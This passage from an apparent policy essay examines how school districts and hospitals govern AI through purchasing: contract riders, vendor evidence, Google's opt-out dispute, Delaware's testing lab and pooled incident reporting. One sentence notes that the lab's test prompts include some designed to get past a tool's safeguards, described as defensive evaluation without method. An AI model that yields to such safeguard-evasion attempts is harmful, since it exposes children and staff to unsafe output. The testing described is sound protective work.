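Microsoft has made the largest written concessions. A week after New York and Los Angeles announced their restrictions, it accepted a contract rider written by the American Federation of Teachers, a national union. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that the rider forbids training AI models on student or educator data, prohibits chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment, and requires notice of a data breach within 72 hours. A district can end the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms. Anthropic has since adopted the same standards. The union and Microsoft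 must have been talking before the cities announced their restrictions in September, but parents had been campaigning for months by then.

The rider protects only districts that add it to their contracts, and by early December about two dozen had expressed interest. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who founded Parents for A.I. Caution, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they don't address what AI does to children's learning and well-being. She is right about that omission, but the rider does give districts a right to damages, which is worth more than what most get from a standard contract.

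Suppliers offer much less evidence that their products work. EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, looked at ten vendors that had added AI to theirs. Apfel (2026) reports in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* that only one supplied third-party evidence that the AI improved learning. Some of the others may have had no studies to share, rather than refusing to share them. Non-disclosure agreements are a clearer case of refusal, although buyers can also use them as an excuse. Hidalgo found that New York's Education Department told parents it couldn't name its AI products because of such agreements with vendors, while a city report named seven of them.

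On 3 November Google confirmed that it will not let schools turn off its AI tools and keep Google Search. Mills (2026), in *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access*, reports that a Google vice-president cited the "deep integration" of the two. The cut-off is due in January, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*. Los Angeles responded by quietly disabling the AI summaries in its search results, and other districts are considering dropping Google's products altogether unless it gives them a permanent way to avoid the AI (AsiaOne's *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026)). Thirty-nine Democrats in Washington have asked federal regulators to investigate.

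Google has less reason to give way than the companies that did so in New York, because districts can't leave it as easily. A district can replace a reading program over a summer. But Google supplies many districts with laptops, email, documents and search, so leaving would disrupt every classroom, and the company knows this. Google might still give way if enough districts left together, but by early December it had not.

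### What an institution can check and what it can't

Even a buyer with strong bargaining power can do only some of the work of making AI safe.

| Safety task | What a school, hospital or employer can do | What only a developer or government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test on local data | Run the tool on its own records before launch | Little, without access to those records |
| Limit access | Block tools on its own devices and decide what an agent may open | Restrict the model for everyone |
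| Report incidents | Record and pass on the errors its staff notice | Fix the model, or compel others to report |
| Stop use | Switch the tool off or end the contract | Withdraw it from all customers |
| Examine training | Read what the vendor chooses or has promised to disclose | Inspect the data and methods |
| Test for dangerous abilities, such as help with a biological weapon | Very little | Run specialist tests, including on unreleased models |
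| Delay release | Wait before buying | Hold the model back |

Governments can do the tasks in the last column only where a law or an agreement with the developer lets them. Some institutions are also exceptions. For example, a university with a strong computer-science department can test a model whose weights anyone can download, but only after the developer has released it.

One reading of this evidence is that many buyers together set a working standard. The best support comes from data protection. Hospitals, banks and school districts all asked for roughly the same data protection promise, and a business can now get it from several suppliers without any AI statute. The buyers also understood what they were asking for, and a supplier that broke the promise would risk a lawsuit.

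Alternatively, local rules may reassure people while risks in the model itself go unchecked. Many products run on a few companies' models, so institutions can approve different tools and still miss the same flaw. A parent who hears that a district has "vetted" a chatbot may not realise that the review covered only privacy. This reassurance could also weaken demand for a statute, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

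Which reading fits depends largely on who would suffer the harm. A hospital will pay to find out whether a program misses sepsis, because its own patients would be hurt and could sue. It has almost no commercial reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help a stranger attack a power grid. The same is true of other buyers, so adding more of them doesn't help. A very large customer could require the developer's own test results as a condition of sale, but it would have to take them on trust. The bills before Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model address this risk, which purchasing does almost nothing to reduce.

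### Pooled testing and shared incident reports

Sharing the work that institutions can do helps those without experts. Delaware's AI Assurance Lab tests school products for every district and charter school in the state. The lab began after a statewide scan found that some school systems couldn't tell whether AI tools were processing student data, and that schools often used products in ways the vendors hadn't described. A vendor's own test results may be of little use when teachers use the tool for another purpose.

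*Written Testimony of Delaware Education Secretary Cynthia “Cindy” Marten* describes the procedure to a US Senate subcommittee. Reviewers first read the vendor's documents on privacy, security, accessibility and intended use. Then educators and state staff run prepared prompts through the tool. Some imitate ordinary classroom situations, some leave out information the tool would need, and some are designed to get past its safeguards. The reviewers save every output, score it on a common rubric and give written evidence for each score. The vendor can reply before the lab settles its findings, which the lab is meant to publish.

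The findings don't bind anyone, so a district may buy a tool that did badly. Marten's testimony includes no results for any product, so it doesn't show how often tools fail or whether vendors fix what the lab finds. Delaware also aims to have at least 75 per cent of its districts and charter schools using AI tools by June 2028. An agency with that target may find it awkward to publish a series of poor scores.

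Lab tests can show that an AI tutor gives a child a wrong or unsafe answer, but finding out whether children learn more with it requires comparing pupils who use it with pupils who don't. *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), by the non-profit Accelerate, cites a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Twenty gave strong causal evidence, none of it from American schools. Accelerate commissioned independent classroom evaluations in 2025–26 and promises to publish a synopsis of each, including those with disappointing results. A separate public portal has already identified some promising tools and others that could hurt achievement (Schwartz (2026), in *New Project Identifies Strengths and Weaknesses*).

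Buyers seem to want help assessing AI products. When the non-profit Digital Promise launched a certification for responsibly designed school AI, a manager in Denver's school district said it gave "insight into AI tools that we currently lack" (*A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement*, 2025). Australia and New Zealand already share an assessment of school software, Safer Technologies for Schools, so that each school doesn't have to question the same vendor about security and privacy.

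Testing before purchase will miss rare faults, but shared incident reporting can help reveal them. Suppose a note-writing program records the wrong dose once in every 10,000 notes, and a hospital produces 2,000 notes a month. The hospital has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one such error in a month, and it would probably treat a single case as a fluke. A hundred such hospitals would produce about 20 errors a month. Even if staff noticed and reported only one in ten, a body such as ECRI, which has collected reports of AI errors since August, would receive about two reports a month and could see a pattern within a few months.

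Naming the underlying model and its version in each report would make it possible to spot faults that products share sooner. Three note-writing programs with different brand names may run on the same model, and a fault in that model would otherwise look like three unrelated problems. A hospital often doesn't know which model a vendor uses or when the vendor last changed it, but the hospital can require the vendor to disclose this as a condition of the contract.

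Incident reports can reveal a fault only if it turns up in ordinary work. No nurse will ask a note-writing program how to make a virus more contagious, so a hundred hospitals could pool their reports for years without learning whether the underlying model could explain how.
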